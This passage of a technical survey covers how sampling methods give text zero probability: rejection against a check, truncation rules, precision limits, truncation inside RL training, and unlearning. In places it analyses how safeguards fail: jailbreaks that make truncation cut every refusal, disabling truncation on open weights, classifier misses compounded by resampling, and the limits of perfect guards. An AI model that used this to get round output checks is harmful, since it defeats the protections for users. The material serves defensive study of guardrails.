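Removing a banned word from the options at every step and rescaling the remaining probabilities takes less compute. The word then never appears, but the resulting distribution isn't $g$. Kim and colleagues use a ban on "malaria" as an example. A text that begins "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" will probably end in the banned word, so $g$ makes that beginning less likely, while removing the word at each step leaves the beginning as likely as before.

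In a hypothetical two-step example, the model first picks the opening "Mosquitoes spread" or "Storms bring" with equal probability. It then continues with "malaria" 90% of the time after "Mosquitoes spread" and 10% of the time after "Storms bring".

| Text | Reference model | Reject whole texts ($g$) | Remove the word at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes spread malaria | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Mosquitoes spread ague | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
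| Storms bring malaria | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Storms bring floods | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Both methods enforce the ban. The sentence in the second row uses "ague", an old name for malaria, so a ban on one word would miss it. Rejecting whole texts doubles the probability of that sentence, while removing the banned word at each step multiplies it by ten. Token-level removal keeps the text that led up to the banned word and forces the model to finish it some other way, whereas rejection starts again from the beginning.

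*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes what a token-by-token sampler would need to match $g$. Let $\Phi(v)$ be the probability that the model finishes with an acceptable text if it samples freely after adding token $v$. The correct next-token probability is proportional to the model's own probability times $\Phi(v)$. In the example, $\Phi$ is 0.1 for "Mosquitoes spread" and 0.9 for "Storms bring", which changes their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.1 and 0.9. Plain token removal treats $\Phi$ as 1 for every allowed token, and it is exact only if $\Phi$ is the same for all of them.

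The distortion is small when the reference model rarely breaks the rule. Removing tokens can only raise the probabilities of those that remain, so every acceptable text is at least as likely as under the reference model. The same is true under $g$, so the two distributions share at least $Z$ of their probability, and the total variation distance between them is at most $1 - Z$. This bound is 0.01 in the running example and 0.5 in the table, where the actual distance is 0.4.

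When nearly every output breaks the rule, the bound allows almost any distortion. Nie and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write balanced strings of brackets. Without help, the model succeeds only about once in ten million attempts. Token removal made every string valid, but the total variation distance from $g$ was 0.996, where 1 means no overlap.

### Targets that no efficient model matches

A network that masks tokens can give some outputs exactly zero probability, but Kim and colleagues prove that sometimes no efficient model can have $g$ as its own distribution. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the text's length. The proof assumes that P does not equal NP, meaning that for some problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but can't quickly find out whether a solution exists. Under this assumption, there is an efficient reference model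 and an efficient check for which no efficient token-by-token model can produce exactly the same set of outputs as $g$.

The proof uses 3SAT puzzles, which are lists of conditions on true-or-false variables. The reference model generates a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, right or wrong, and a quick check confirms that the solution works. Under $g$, a puzzle can appear only if it has a solution. If some efficient model could produce exactly the same texts as $g$, we could feed it any puzzle and multiply the probabilities it gives the puzzle's tokens. The product would be positive if the puzzle had a solution and zero otherwise, so we could decide 3SAT quickly, which would mean that P equals NP.

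Even a simple check can create this difficulty, such as a ban on the word "bad" when the reference model writes it after every wrong solution. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, use a similar construction to show that merely requiring a text to end at a given length can make $Z$ as hard to compute as counting all of a puzzle's solutions.

These are worst cases, and some constraints are easy. If the output must begin with a given text, no search is needed, since the model can continue from that text. If the next word depended only on the last few words, as in older language models, a program could also calculate $\Phi$ exactly for a banned word. Neural networks use the whole preceding text, so this method doesn't work for them.

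Sometimes a token-by-token model can't even closely approximate the correct distribution. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers texts that state a number and then its prime factors. An ordinary program can write these easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a token-by-token model has to write the number first and then factor it. If factoring is hard, the distance between any such model's distribution and the correct one is at least 0.99 once the numbers are long enough.

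*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The obstacle remains even if the model carries a small private memory from token to token, but it disappears if the model can insert tokens anywhere, because the model can then write the factors first.

### Train a proposal, then reject

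GUARD settles for an approximation and leaves the guarantee to the check. Developers fine-tune the reference model into a proposal $a'$ that resembles $g$ and then sample from $a'$ until an output passes. If $A$ is the proposal's acceptance rate, the outputs follow the distribution

$$g'(y) = \frac{a'(y)\, b(y)}{A}, \qquad A = \sum_y a'(y)\, b(y)$$

Every output that fails the check has exactly zero probability under $g'$, however badly the fine-tuning went. The check produces these zeros during sampling, so they disappear if someone runs the weights of $a'$ without it.

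Fine-tuning determines the cost and how closely $g'$ resembles $g$, and one number controls both. On acceptable outputs $a'(y) = A\,g'(y)$, so averaging $\ln(g/a')$ under $g$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, a') = \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, g') - \ln A$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so if training brings $\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, a')$ down to 1 nat, at least $e^{-1}$, or about 37%, of the proposals pass, and $g'$ is within 1 nat of $g$.

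GUARD uses $\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, a')$, which is finite because a softmax network $a'$ gives every acceptable output nonzero probability. The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(a' \,\|\, g)$, would be infinite for every softmax network, because $a'$ can produce outputs that $g$ can't.

The proposal could also be a model from ordinary preference tuning. If that model is the KL-penalized optimum, rejecting its harmful answers with an accurate check gives exactly SafeDPO's ideal policy, which SafeDPO's training can only approach. In the running example at $\beta = 0.1$, this requires about one extra attempt per 2.2 million answers.

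Kim and colleagues compare three ways of obtaining a proposal. The first prompts the model for the required property. The second samples from the reference model and fine-tunes on the acceptable outputs, which means discarding nearly all the samples when few pass. The third, distributional policy gradient (DPG), samples from the current proposal and weights each acceptable output by $g(y)/a'(y)$. As the proposal improves, more of its samples pass and the training signal gets stronger. DPG starts slowly because few samples pass at first, so they begin it with outputs from the prompted model.

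### Two experiments with rare properties

In the first experiment, Gemma-2B generated 30-token texts without a prompt, and the check accepted those that contained "amazing". In the second, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories continued five gloomy openings, and the check accepted a story if a sentiment classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98 for positivity. Similarity in the table is the average resemblance between pairs of texts, so a lower number means more variety.

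| | Required word | Happy ending |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, reference model | 0.0023 | 0.005 |
| Acceptance rate, GUARD's proposal | 0.416 | 0.306 |
| Attempts per accepted text, before and after | 435 and 2.4 | 200 and 3.3 |
| Similarity under the target $g$ | 0.365 | 0.876 |
| Similarity under GUARD | 0.372 | 0.868 |
| Similarity with prompting and rejection | 0.488 | 0.956 |

Prompting raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the texts became more alike and "amazing" tended to come near the start. GUARD's texts were about as varied as the target's. In the first experiment, training the proposal took 800,000 samples. Counting samples alone, the trained proposal saves that many after about 1,850 accepted texts.

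In the first experiment, Kim and colleagues also tried a simple rule that let the model write freely and forced "amazing" as the last token if it hadn't yet appeared. Every output passed the check, but the rule's distribution was far from the target $g$, with a KL distance of 6.06 nats against 0.633 for GUARD. The 6.06 is almost exactly $\ln 435$, because texts where the model writes the word without being forced keep their original probability under the rule, while $g$ makes them 435 times as likely.

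More elaborate samplers can bring $g'$ closer to $g$, but they require more computation. In a test with a deliberately poor proposal, a method called quasi-rejection sampling halved an approximate measure of the distance using 1.36 times as much computation as plain rejection. A random-walk method needed ten times as much.

GUARD was tested on small, old models, and neither task was about safety. Both checks required outputs that the model rarely produces, whereas a safety check usually removes rare outputs. Where 99% of the reference model's answers already pass, plain rejection takes few attempts and GUARD's training adds little. The training would matter on prompts where the model nearly always gives harmful answers. A developer could also stop after a fixed number of attempts and return a standard refusal that passes the check, which would keep the probability of failing outputs at zero.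 On the jailbreak prompt that takes ten attempts on average, a limit of 20 would produce that refusal 12% of the time.

Two of GUARD's researchers later used the same kind of target to train models for mathematical proofs. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) filter out incorrect answers, keep the relative probabilities of the correct ones, and use α-divergences to train the model towards the resulting distribution. Their method covered more problems than earlier ones. The trained network on its own still gives every output a nonzero probability, so it can write an incorrect proof.

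### Exact sampling with fewer attempts

Rejection wastes computation because it can generate the same unacceptable text repeatedly. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, record beginnings that can't lead to an acceptable text and subtract their probability from later attempts. If the first attempt in the malaria example is "Mosquitoes spread malaria", the method removes that text's probability of 0.45 and rescales everything else. The next attempt starts with "Mosquitoes spread" only 9% of the time, and the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 91%. The accepted texts still follow $g$ exactly because all acceptable texts keep their relative probabilities.

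In tests on writing database queries with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GUARD needed 1.11 attempts per query, compared with 2.06 for plain rejection. Its queries gave the right result 57.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for token removal. On a harder task, writing valid XML files, GUARD produced 100 valid files in 440 attempts, while plain rejection produced fewer than 100 in 2,000.

These gains depend on recognizing early that a text will fail however it continues. A grammar checker can do this because later text can't fix a misplaced bracket, but a check for harm often can't, because a dangerous-sounding opening may turn into a warning or a refusal. Parys and colleagues note that the method stays exact without early checks, but it then removes little more than the specific texts that have already failed.

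*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to estimate $\Phi$ from the state of the grammar checker, instead of rejecting outputs. The KL divergence from $g$ fell to between a fifth and a quarter of its value under token removal, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. Errors in the estimate change only the relative probabilities of acceptable texts, because the checker still removes every invalid token.

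Diffusion language models fill in many positions at once, predicting each one independently within a step. For simple constraints, *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) uses this independence to sample exactly from a step's predictions conditioned on the constraint.

### Who supplies the check

All of this assumes that the check classifies outputs correctly. A short program can do that for a banned phrase, but it isn't obvious that any program could do it for harmfulness.

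Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts. The policy is decidable if some algorithm always halts and correctly reports whether a text is in the set. They prove that if a model can emit every finite text, a computable guard can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones if and only if the policy is decidable. A softmax model with no length limit can, in principle, emit every finite text.

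If an algorithm decides the policy, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose that a perfect guard exists and we want to classify some text. The guard may use the prompt and has to be right only about outputs that the prompt can produce. So we run the model on every combination of prompt and random seed until it emits the text, which must happen eventually, and give the guard that prompt and the text. The guard's classification is correct, so this procedure decides the policy.

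If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. Otherwise a programmer could list and correct the finitely many errors, making the guard perfect. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must therefore also block infinitely many permitted texts.

One undecidable policy forbids every program that would perform a harmful action when run. Given any program P, we can write a second program that runs P and performs the harmful action only if P finishes. A perfect guard could therefore be used to determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. A policy against false statements of arithmetic is also undecidable.

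Other policies can be enforced exactly. A guard can always determine whether an output contains a banned phrase. It can also determine whether a program is harmful by running it, if every program must finish within a number of steps computable from its text. A monitor that sees each action of a running program and can stop it can exactly enforce a ban on listed actions, even though no guard can always predict those actions from the code. With a length limit, there are finitely many outputs, so a perfect guard exists for any policy, at least as a very large lookup table. But if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can construct that guard for every length limit.

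The theorem still allows a guard to reduce the probability of forbidden outputs to exactly zero if it may also block some permitted ones. It also sets no lower bound on the guard's average error. For any distribution of outputs, some finite list of texts covers all but a tiny share of the probability. A guard that passes only the permitted texts on that list never lets anything forbidden through and rarely blocks anything permitted. Amer and colleagues add that a low average error gives little assurance against an attacker who searches for the guard's mistakes.

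### What a classifier misses

In practice, the check for harm is usually a learned classifier, and rejection gives exactly zero probability only to the outputs that the classifier flags. The classifier must also be deterministic, because an output that it flags only 99% of the time can still get through.

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, use "residual risk" for the chance that a harmful output passes the check. Rejection sampling can turn a small residual risk into a large share of harmful answers. Suppose that a classifier misses 5% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The table compares sampling until something passes with a system that makes one attempt and refuses if the classifier flags it:

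| Prompt | Harmful with no check | Retry until one passes | Refuse if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1% | 0.052% | 0.05% |
| Jailbreak | 90% | 31% | 4.5% |

On the jailbreak prompt, most outputs are harmful, so the sampler has to resample many times, and the classifier can make a mistake each time. Refusing immediately instead of resampling avoids this, but the system then refuses 86% of the time on that prompt and no longer stays close to the reference model, as GUARD was designed to do.

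Fine-tuning the proposal doesn't help with the missed answers, because the target $g$ includes them. On the jailbreak prompt, their probability is 31% under $g$, up from 4.5% under the reference model, so training towards $g$ makes the network produce them more often.

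## Top-k, top-p and other truncation at generation time

Truncation uses only the model's own probabilities, whereas a rejection check needs a definition of harm. At each step, the sampler sets the probabilities of the least likely tokens to exactly zero and rescales the rest. Which tokens it removes depends only on how likely they are given the text so far, so harmful tokens can remain if they are probable.

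### Four rules on one distribution

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, give the form that all such methods share. The sampler chooses an allowed set $A$ of tokens and draws from

$$q(v) = \begin{cases} p(v)/Z & \text{if } v \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z = \sum_{v \in A} p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$. The methods differ in how they choose $A$:

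- Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability is at least $p$.
- Min-p keeps every token at least $\rho$ times as likely as the top token.
- Fixed-threshold sampling keeps every token with a probability above $\epsilon$.

Suppose someone makes a dangerous request and the answer can start with one of six tokens. The first three begin refusals, and the last three begin harmful answers.

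| First token | Model | Top-k, $k=3$ | Top-p, $p=0.9$ | Min-p, $\rho=0.05$ | Threshold, $\epsilon=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.526 | 0.505 | 0.667 |
| I | 0.25 | 0.287 | 0.263 | 0.253 | 0.333 |
| Unfortunately | 0.12 | 0.138 | 0.126 | 0.121 | 0 |
| Here | 0.08 | 0 | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Sure | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Step | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model assigns the harmful openings a total probability of 13%. Top-k and the fixed threshold reduce this to zero, while top-p leaves 8.4% and min-p leaves 12.1%. These results depend on the settings as well as the rules, since top-k with $k=4$ would have kept "Here".

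Min-p limits how far a token's logit can fall below the highest logit. At temperature 1, $\rho = 0.05$ cuts every token whose logit is more than $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ below that maximum. An entmax output layer also cuts at a fixed gap, but it is part of the network, not a sampler setting like min-p.

### What happens to whole texts

Truncation makes a text impossible to generate if it removes any one of the text's tokens, but otherwise the text remains possible, however improbable it is as a whole. For example, top-p with any $p$ above 0.5 keeps every token of the earlier 200-token text, in which each token has probability one half.

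A harmful answer can survive truncation in the same way. Suppose the model reaches it through four choices, each between two tokens, and the harmful option has probability 0.32 each time. The answer's total probability is $0.32^4$, or about 1%, as in the running example. Top-p at 0.95 keeps both options at every step, so this probability is unchanged.

Truncation also makes surviving texts more likely. If the sampler discards 3% of the probability at each of 200 steps, every 200-token text that survives becomes $0.97^{-200} \approx 440$ times as likely, whether it is harmful or not. The greedy answer, made of the top token at every step, always survives top-k, top-p and min-p, so if it is harmful, these rules can only make it more likely.

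### Undoing the smoothing

Why does deleting possible tokens improve text at all? Hewitt and colleagues start from the infinite log-loss that a model risks by giving any word zero probability. A model can't know exactly which words are impossible in each context, so it hedges by giving every word a little probability. They describe the result as a mixture:

$$p = \lambda\, p^* + (1 - \lambda)\, Q$$

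where $p^*$ is the true distribution of the next word, $Q$ is close to uniform, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. Truncation tries to undo this smoothing by recovering the support of $p^*$.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.99 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. The smoothing gives each word only about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, but 87% of 200-word texts contain at least one word drawn from $Q$. One such word can ruin the rest of the text because it puts the model in a context unlike any in its training data. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. After smoothing with a uniform distribution, the model wrote nonsense as soon as it reached a context it had not seen.

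In this account, a word outside the true support has a very low probability, so a sampler shouldn't cut words with a substantial one. Top-p often does. After "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 cuts every other word. A fixed threshold avoids this but fails after "The", where top-p allows over ten thousand words and most of them would be below any practical threshold. The researchers' own rule, η-sampling, lowers the threshold when the model's distribution is spread out:

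$$\eta = \min\left(\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\epsilon}\, e^{-h}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the distribution's entropy in nats. At $\epsilon = 0.0009$, the second term applies when $h$ exceeds 3.5. Human judges found the long documents this method produced more plausible than those from top-p.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove when a threshold keeps only words in the true support. Suppose that the model never underestimates a word's log-probability by more than $\delta$, so every word has $\hat p_j \ge e^{-\delta} p^*_j$, where $\hat p$ is the model's distribution. Probabilities sum to 1, which limits how much the model can overestimate any word $i$:

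$$\hat p_i = 1 - \sum_{j \ne i} \hat p_j \ \le\ 1 - e^{-\delta}(1 - p^*_i) \ \le\ p^*_i + (1 - e^{-\delta})$$

If the model's probability for a word, $\hat p_i$, is above $1 - e^{-\delta}$, then the word's true probability, $p^*_i$, must be above zero. A threshold of at least $1 - e^{-\delta}$ therefore removes every word outside the true support and some words inside it.

The condition is hard to meet. Hewitt and colleagues mention a threshold of 0.0003, which the theorem would justify only if the model never underestimated a possible word's probability by more than about 0.03%. If it underestimated some by up to 10%, the threshold would have to be 0.1.

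Finlayson and colleagues also propose a rule that uses more than a threshold. GPT-2 XL computes the probabilities of 50,257 tokens from a vector of 1,600 numbers, so it can't set them independently, and some errors are unavoidable. The rule uses the output layer's stored vectors to identify tokens whose probability might be due to these errors. It can cut a token while keeping a less likely one.

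How much desmoothing helps safety depends on what the true distribution contains. Finlayson and colleagues use internet text as a stand-in for that distribution. Because people post harmful instructions on the internet, perfect desmoothing would remove gibberish but leave those instructions possible.

### Text that never ends

Truncation can also remove the token that ends a text. Without truncation, a softmax network with bounded activations always gives that token a probability of at least some $\xi > 0$. The chance that a text is still running after $t$ tokens is then at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which goes to zero, so the model eventually stops with probability 1.

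Truncation normally only removes outputs, but Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) prove in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that it can also make possible something that had zero probability under the model. They construct a network that always ranks the end token last. It stops with probability 1 when sampled in full, but never stops under any rule that always cuts at least the lowest-ranked token. Endless texts therefore have a total probability of 0 under the model and 1 under the truncated sampler, so the truncated distribution is not absolutely continuous with respect to the model's.

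The experiments tested how often small networks trained on Wikipedia text failed to stop generating. A continuation counted as a failure if it was still running after 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. Sampling from the full distribution always stopped. Greedy decoding failed to stop for 12.4% of prompts with a simple recurrent network and 1.5% with a better one. Top-p sampling at 0.2 failed for about 0.1% of prompts or fewer. In a separate test with a 117-million-parameter GPT-2, 37.9% of greedy continuations reached a limit of 500 tokens.

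Keeping the end token in the allowed set at every step solves this problem. The token's probability is then at least as high as under the model, which restores the guarantee. A length limit also stops the text, but it may do so in the middle of a sentence.

### Truncation as a safety measure

Truncation removes some harmful answers. Greedy decoding, which is top-k with $k=1$, rules out most of the rare harmful answers that Angell and colleagues found by drawing 10,000 samples per request. But if the greedy answer is harmful, greedy decoding gives it probability 1.

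A different prompt changes what the sampler cuts. Suppose a jailbreak changes the probabilities in the six-token example to 0.70 for "Sure", 0.22 for "Here", 0.04 for "Step", 0.02 for "I", 0.015 for "Sorry" and 0.005 for "Unfortunately". All four rules, at the same settings as before, now cut all three refusals. Truncation therefore removes the model's remaining chance to refuse, raising the probability of a harmful opening from 96% to 100%.

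Temperature also affects which tokens are kept if the sampler applies it before the cut. At temperature 2, the original six probabilities become 0.33, 0.23, 0.16, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.05. Top-p at 0.9 then keeps five tokens instead of four. "Sure" becomes possible again, and the total probability of harmful openings rises from 8.4% to 24%.

Anyone who runs open weights can switch truncation off. *Stale but Stable* (2026) gives the settings as temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0 and top-k −1. Some models come with default truncation settings in a configuration file, such as top-k 20 for Qwen3, but users can change the file. A developer who serves the model only through its own interface can enforce truncation, but which tokens it removes still depends on the prompt.

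### Zeros from rounding

Limited numerical precision can truncate a distribution even when no one has chosen a truncation rule. An exponential that underflows to zero has the same effect as min-p with a tiny $\rho$. The logit gaps given earlier, about 17 in half precision and 104 in single precision, correspond to $\rho \approx 4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $7 \times 10^{-46}$.

The limited precision of random numbers can also cut off unlikely tokens. In the Gumbel-max trick, the noise is $-\ln(-\ln u)$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest value of $u$ below 1 is $1 - 2^{-24}$, so the noise can't exceed about 16.6. In 64-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 36.7. A very unlikely token can be sampled only if its noise is large, so the 32-bit limit can make sampling it impossible.

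*Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* tested this on models that generate text by filling in blanks over many steps. Such a model leaves most positions blank at each step, so a word's probability in any one draw is much smaller than its share of the finished text. A second model was used to measure the perplexity of the finished texts.

| Measure | 64-bit random numbers | 32-bit random numbers | 64-bit, with the 32-bit limit imposed |
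|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the texts | 126.11 | 31.24 | 28.64 |
| Entropy of the texts | 5.66 | 5.17 | 5.12 |

Imposing the limit on 64-bit numbers reproduced the effect, so the truncation itself caused it. Like deliberate truncation, it improved the text's score on the usual metric but reduced its variety.

The effect is much smaller in ordinary sampling. *GRAFT* (2026) drew 400,000 tokens with PyTorch's 32-bit sampler. Together, the unlikely tokens were sampled at 0.993 ± 0.011 times their true probability. This rules out a large reduction in their combined probability, but by the $3/n$ rule, 400,000 draws are too few to show whether a particular token with a probability below about $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ can still be sampled.

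### Truncation inside training

Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses a fast sampler to generate answers and a separate training program to compute the gradients. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing (2022)* applied a top-p mask during training, taking the mask from a periodically updated copy of the policy.

DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) describes a more direct method. Truncating the sampler during training keeps extremely unlikely tokens from becoming targets for optimization. But the trainer still computes a full softmax, which gives the cut tokens nonzero probability. Importance sampling, the kind of reweighting that Angell and colleagues used, is then invalid because it requires the sampler to give nonzero probability to every token that the trainer does (absolute continuity). DeepSeek therefore records which tokens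 the sampler cut and applies the same mask in the trainer. With top-p, this kept the model's language consistent during training, though the report gives no figures for the effect.

Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, work out what happens without the mask. Suppose that every answer scores the same amount $c$ above the baseline, so there is nothing to learn. With full sampling, the average update is zero. With truncated sampling and a full softmax in the trainer, each token's logit changes on average by

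$$\eta\, c\,\bigl(q(v) - p(v)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the top-p column of the six-token table, this is $+0.026\,\eta c$ for "Sorry" and $-0.04\,\eta c$ for "Sure". A positive $c$ therefore makes the cut tokens even less likely, and a negative $c$ makes them more likely.

In a simplified model with one group of likely tokens and one of unlikely tokens, a positive $c$ makes the total probability of the cut tokens approach zero only like $1/t$, as in plain policy gradient, while a negative $c$ raises it to one half in finite time. In real training, $c$ is often negative because long answers fail more often and contribute more tokens to the loss.

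Wang and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model using top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. When they counted overlong answers as failures and did not rescale the trainer's probabilities over the kept tokens, accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell from 45.8% to zero in 50 steps. With rescaling, accuracy reached about 69% after 100 steps. A nine-billion-parameter model, already trained for 20 steps without rescaling, started at 78.7%. Ten steps later, its accuracy was 75.3% without rescaling, 84.2% with it and 84.0% with no truncation. Part of the gain may be recovery from damage done in the first 20 steps.

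Importance weights barely reduce the drift, because the ratio $p(v)/q(v)$ is $Z$ for every kept token, and $Z$ averaged 0.99 in these runs. In the experiments, 98% of the drift remained. Rescaling over the kept tokens is equivalent to DeepSeek's mask and to the correction that *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) derives for any mismatch between the two programs. This correction subtracts the average gradient under the sampler from each token's gradient, which makes the average update zero when all rewards are equal.

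Many developers avoid the issue by not truncating during training, as *Stale but Stable* did. Among 55 reports and public recipes that disclosed their training sampler, Wang and colleagues found 46 that had no truncation and no temperature mismatch, and only two that truncated and applied a correction.

*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to cut unlikely tokens. The sampler and trainer round their calculations differently, so their logits differ slightly even with identical weights. If each logit is off by at most $\epsilon_{\max}$, the error in the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ is at most about $2\epsilon_{\max}(1 - p)$. With $\epsilon_{\max} = 0.05$, this bound is 0.001 for a token with probability 0.99 and about 0.1 for a very rare one. The errors also don't average out, because the rare tokens that get sampled tend to be ones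 whose probability the sampler has overestimated.

They apply min-p in both programs with $\rho = e^{-13}$, or about $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$. When they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, training collapsed early with the uncorrected method but stayed stable with pruning. Pruning combined with a form of importance sampling scored 26.55% higher on a 2025 mathematics contest than the uncorrected method did at its peak.

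Li and colleagues also prove that pruning changes the expected reward by at most $R_{\max}\, T\, (1 - Z_{\min})$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward, $T$ is the number of tokens and $Z_{\min}$ is the smallest share of probability kept at any step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and their limit of 16,384 tokens, the bound is uninformative if any step can lose more than 0.006% of the probability. The argument that the bias is small therefore depends on their statement that pruning keeps practically all the probability in nearly every context.

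Pruned tokens don't always have exactly zero probability in the trainer. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with roughly the range of single precision, the trainer sets a pruned token's logit to −50 instead of minus infinity to prevent errors in the gradient. The token's weight in the softmax is $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, which bfloat16 can represent but half precision would round to zero.

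Applying the mask in the trainer also keeps training from directly changing the logits of cut tokens. *Sampler Replay* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026) treats the mask as one case of replaying the sampler's computations in the trainer, and argues that training should aim to improve the sampler, since that is what people use. When the trainer uses the sampler's distribution $q$, the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit is $A\,q(v)$ for every token except the one sampled, where $A$ is the answer's advantage, its reward relative to the baseline. For a cut token, $q(v)$ is zero, so its logit changes only through weights it shares with other tokens. If the mask always cuts the first token of a harmful continuation, training never samples that continuation at that point and so never penalizes it. The continuation may then be about as likely as it was before training if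 someone later runs the weights without truncation.

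## Unlearning: how far forgotten text is from zero

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reproduces particular training data, such as private details, copyrighted text or knowledge useful for building weapons. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning the weights, so the softmax still gives the forgotten text some probability. The size of that probability depends on the training loss, and under one common definition of unlearning, the right target isn't zero.

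### Two standards that can conflict

Developers divide the training data into a forget set and a retain set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, aim for a model that behaves like one trained only on the retain set. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead ask that the model not answer the forget set's questions. A model that replies "I don't know" to all of these questions meets the second goal, but not the first if a retrained model would have guessed.

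A retrained model can give the right answer by guessing. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MUSE-News, a benchmark of questions about BBC articles. One question asks which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. The retrained model produced a string of meaningless codes with greedy decoding, but it gave 669 in the worst of 64 samples.

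The question itself probably explains this, because a new number for route 666 is likely to be close to the old one. If one sample in five contains another number in the 660s, with all nine equally likely, each sample has a 2.2% chance of being right. The chance that 64 samples include the right answer is then 76%. The model may also have learned the number from other reports of the same news, which remain after one article is removed.

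That second explanation doesn't work for TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. A retrained model still gave the supposedly forgotten answer in 17% of samples, and the chance of at least one such answer in 128 samples averaged 62% across questions. Some facts, such as an author's genre, are easier to guess because they have few plausible values. A full name is harder, and in one example the retrained model got the name wrong in all 128 samples. Errors by the automated judge may also contribute. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 200, it would flag at least one of 128 answers for 47% of questions.

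Over-unlearning means pushing the probability of an answer below the retrained model's level. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, explain why it can be harmful. A bank might want a model that has forgotten the 2008 financial crisis, to test what it would have decided beforehand. If the true expectation of a recession at the time was 20%, an over-unlearned model would give a lower figure. But they consider aggressive suppression reasonable for toxic content.

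### What certified unlearning guarantees

Certified unlearning makes the comparison with retraining precise. It borrows from differential privacy, which limits how much one piece of data can change the result of a random computation. Training involves randomness, so retraining produces a distribution over models, and so does unlearning. Let $A$ be the model that retraining produces and $U$ the model that unlearning produces. An $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ certificate requires, for every set $T$ of models,

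$$P(U \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(A \in T) + \delta, \qquad P(A \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(U \in T) + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the two procedures are hard to tell apart. When $\delta = 0$, any set of models that has probability zero under one procedure also has probability zero under the other, so the two distributions are mutually absolutely continuous.

This agreement about which models are impossible doesn't make any text impossible. Two procedures can agree perfectly and still produce only softmax networks, which give every text a nonzero probability.

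The certificate does limit how often a text appears. Drawing a model and then sampling an answer from it is a single random process, so the same inequalities hold for the answer's probability, averaged over the randomness in training. If retrained models output 669 in 1.5% of samples on average, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$ unlearned models must output it in 1.36% to 1.66%. So the certificate rules out an average of zero for any text that retrained models can produce. A positive $\delta$ allows zero for very rare texts, but it also allows some texts to appear more often. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a secret that a retrained model would practically never guess could still appear about once in 100,000 samples.

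These certificates are not yet feasible for large language models. Scholten and colleagues point out that the methods change how the original model is trained, so they can't be applied to a model that already exists. Some also need the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which Zhang and colleagues describe as intractable to compute at this scale.

### Gradient ascent never lets up

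In practice, developers use cheaper losses without guarantees. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[\ln \pi(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

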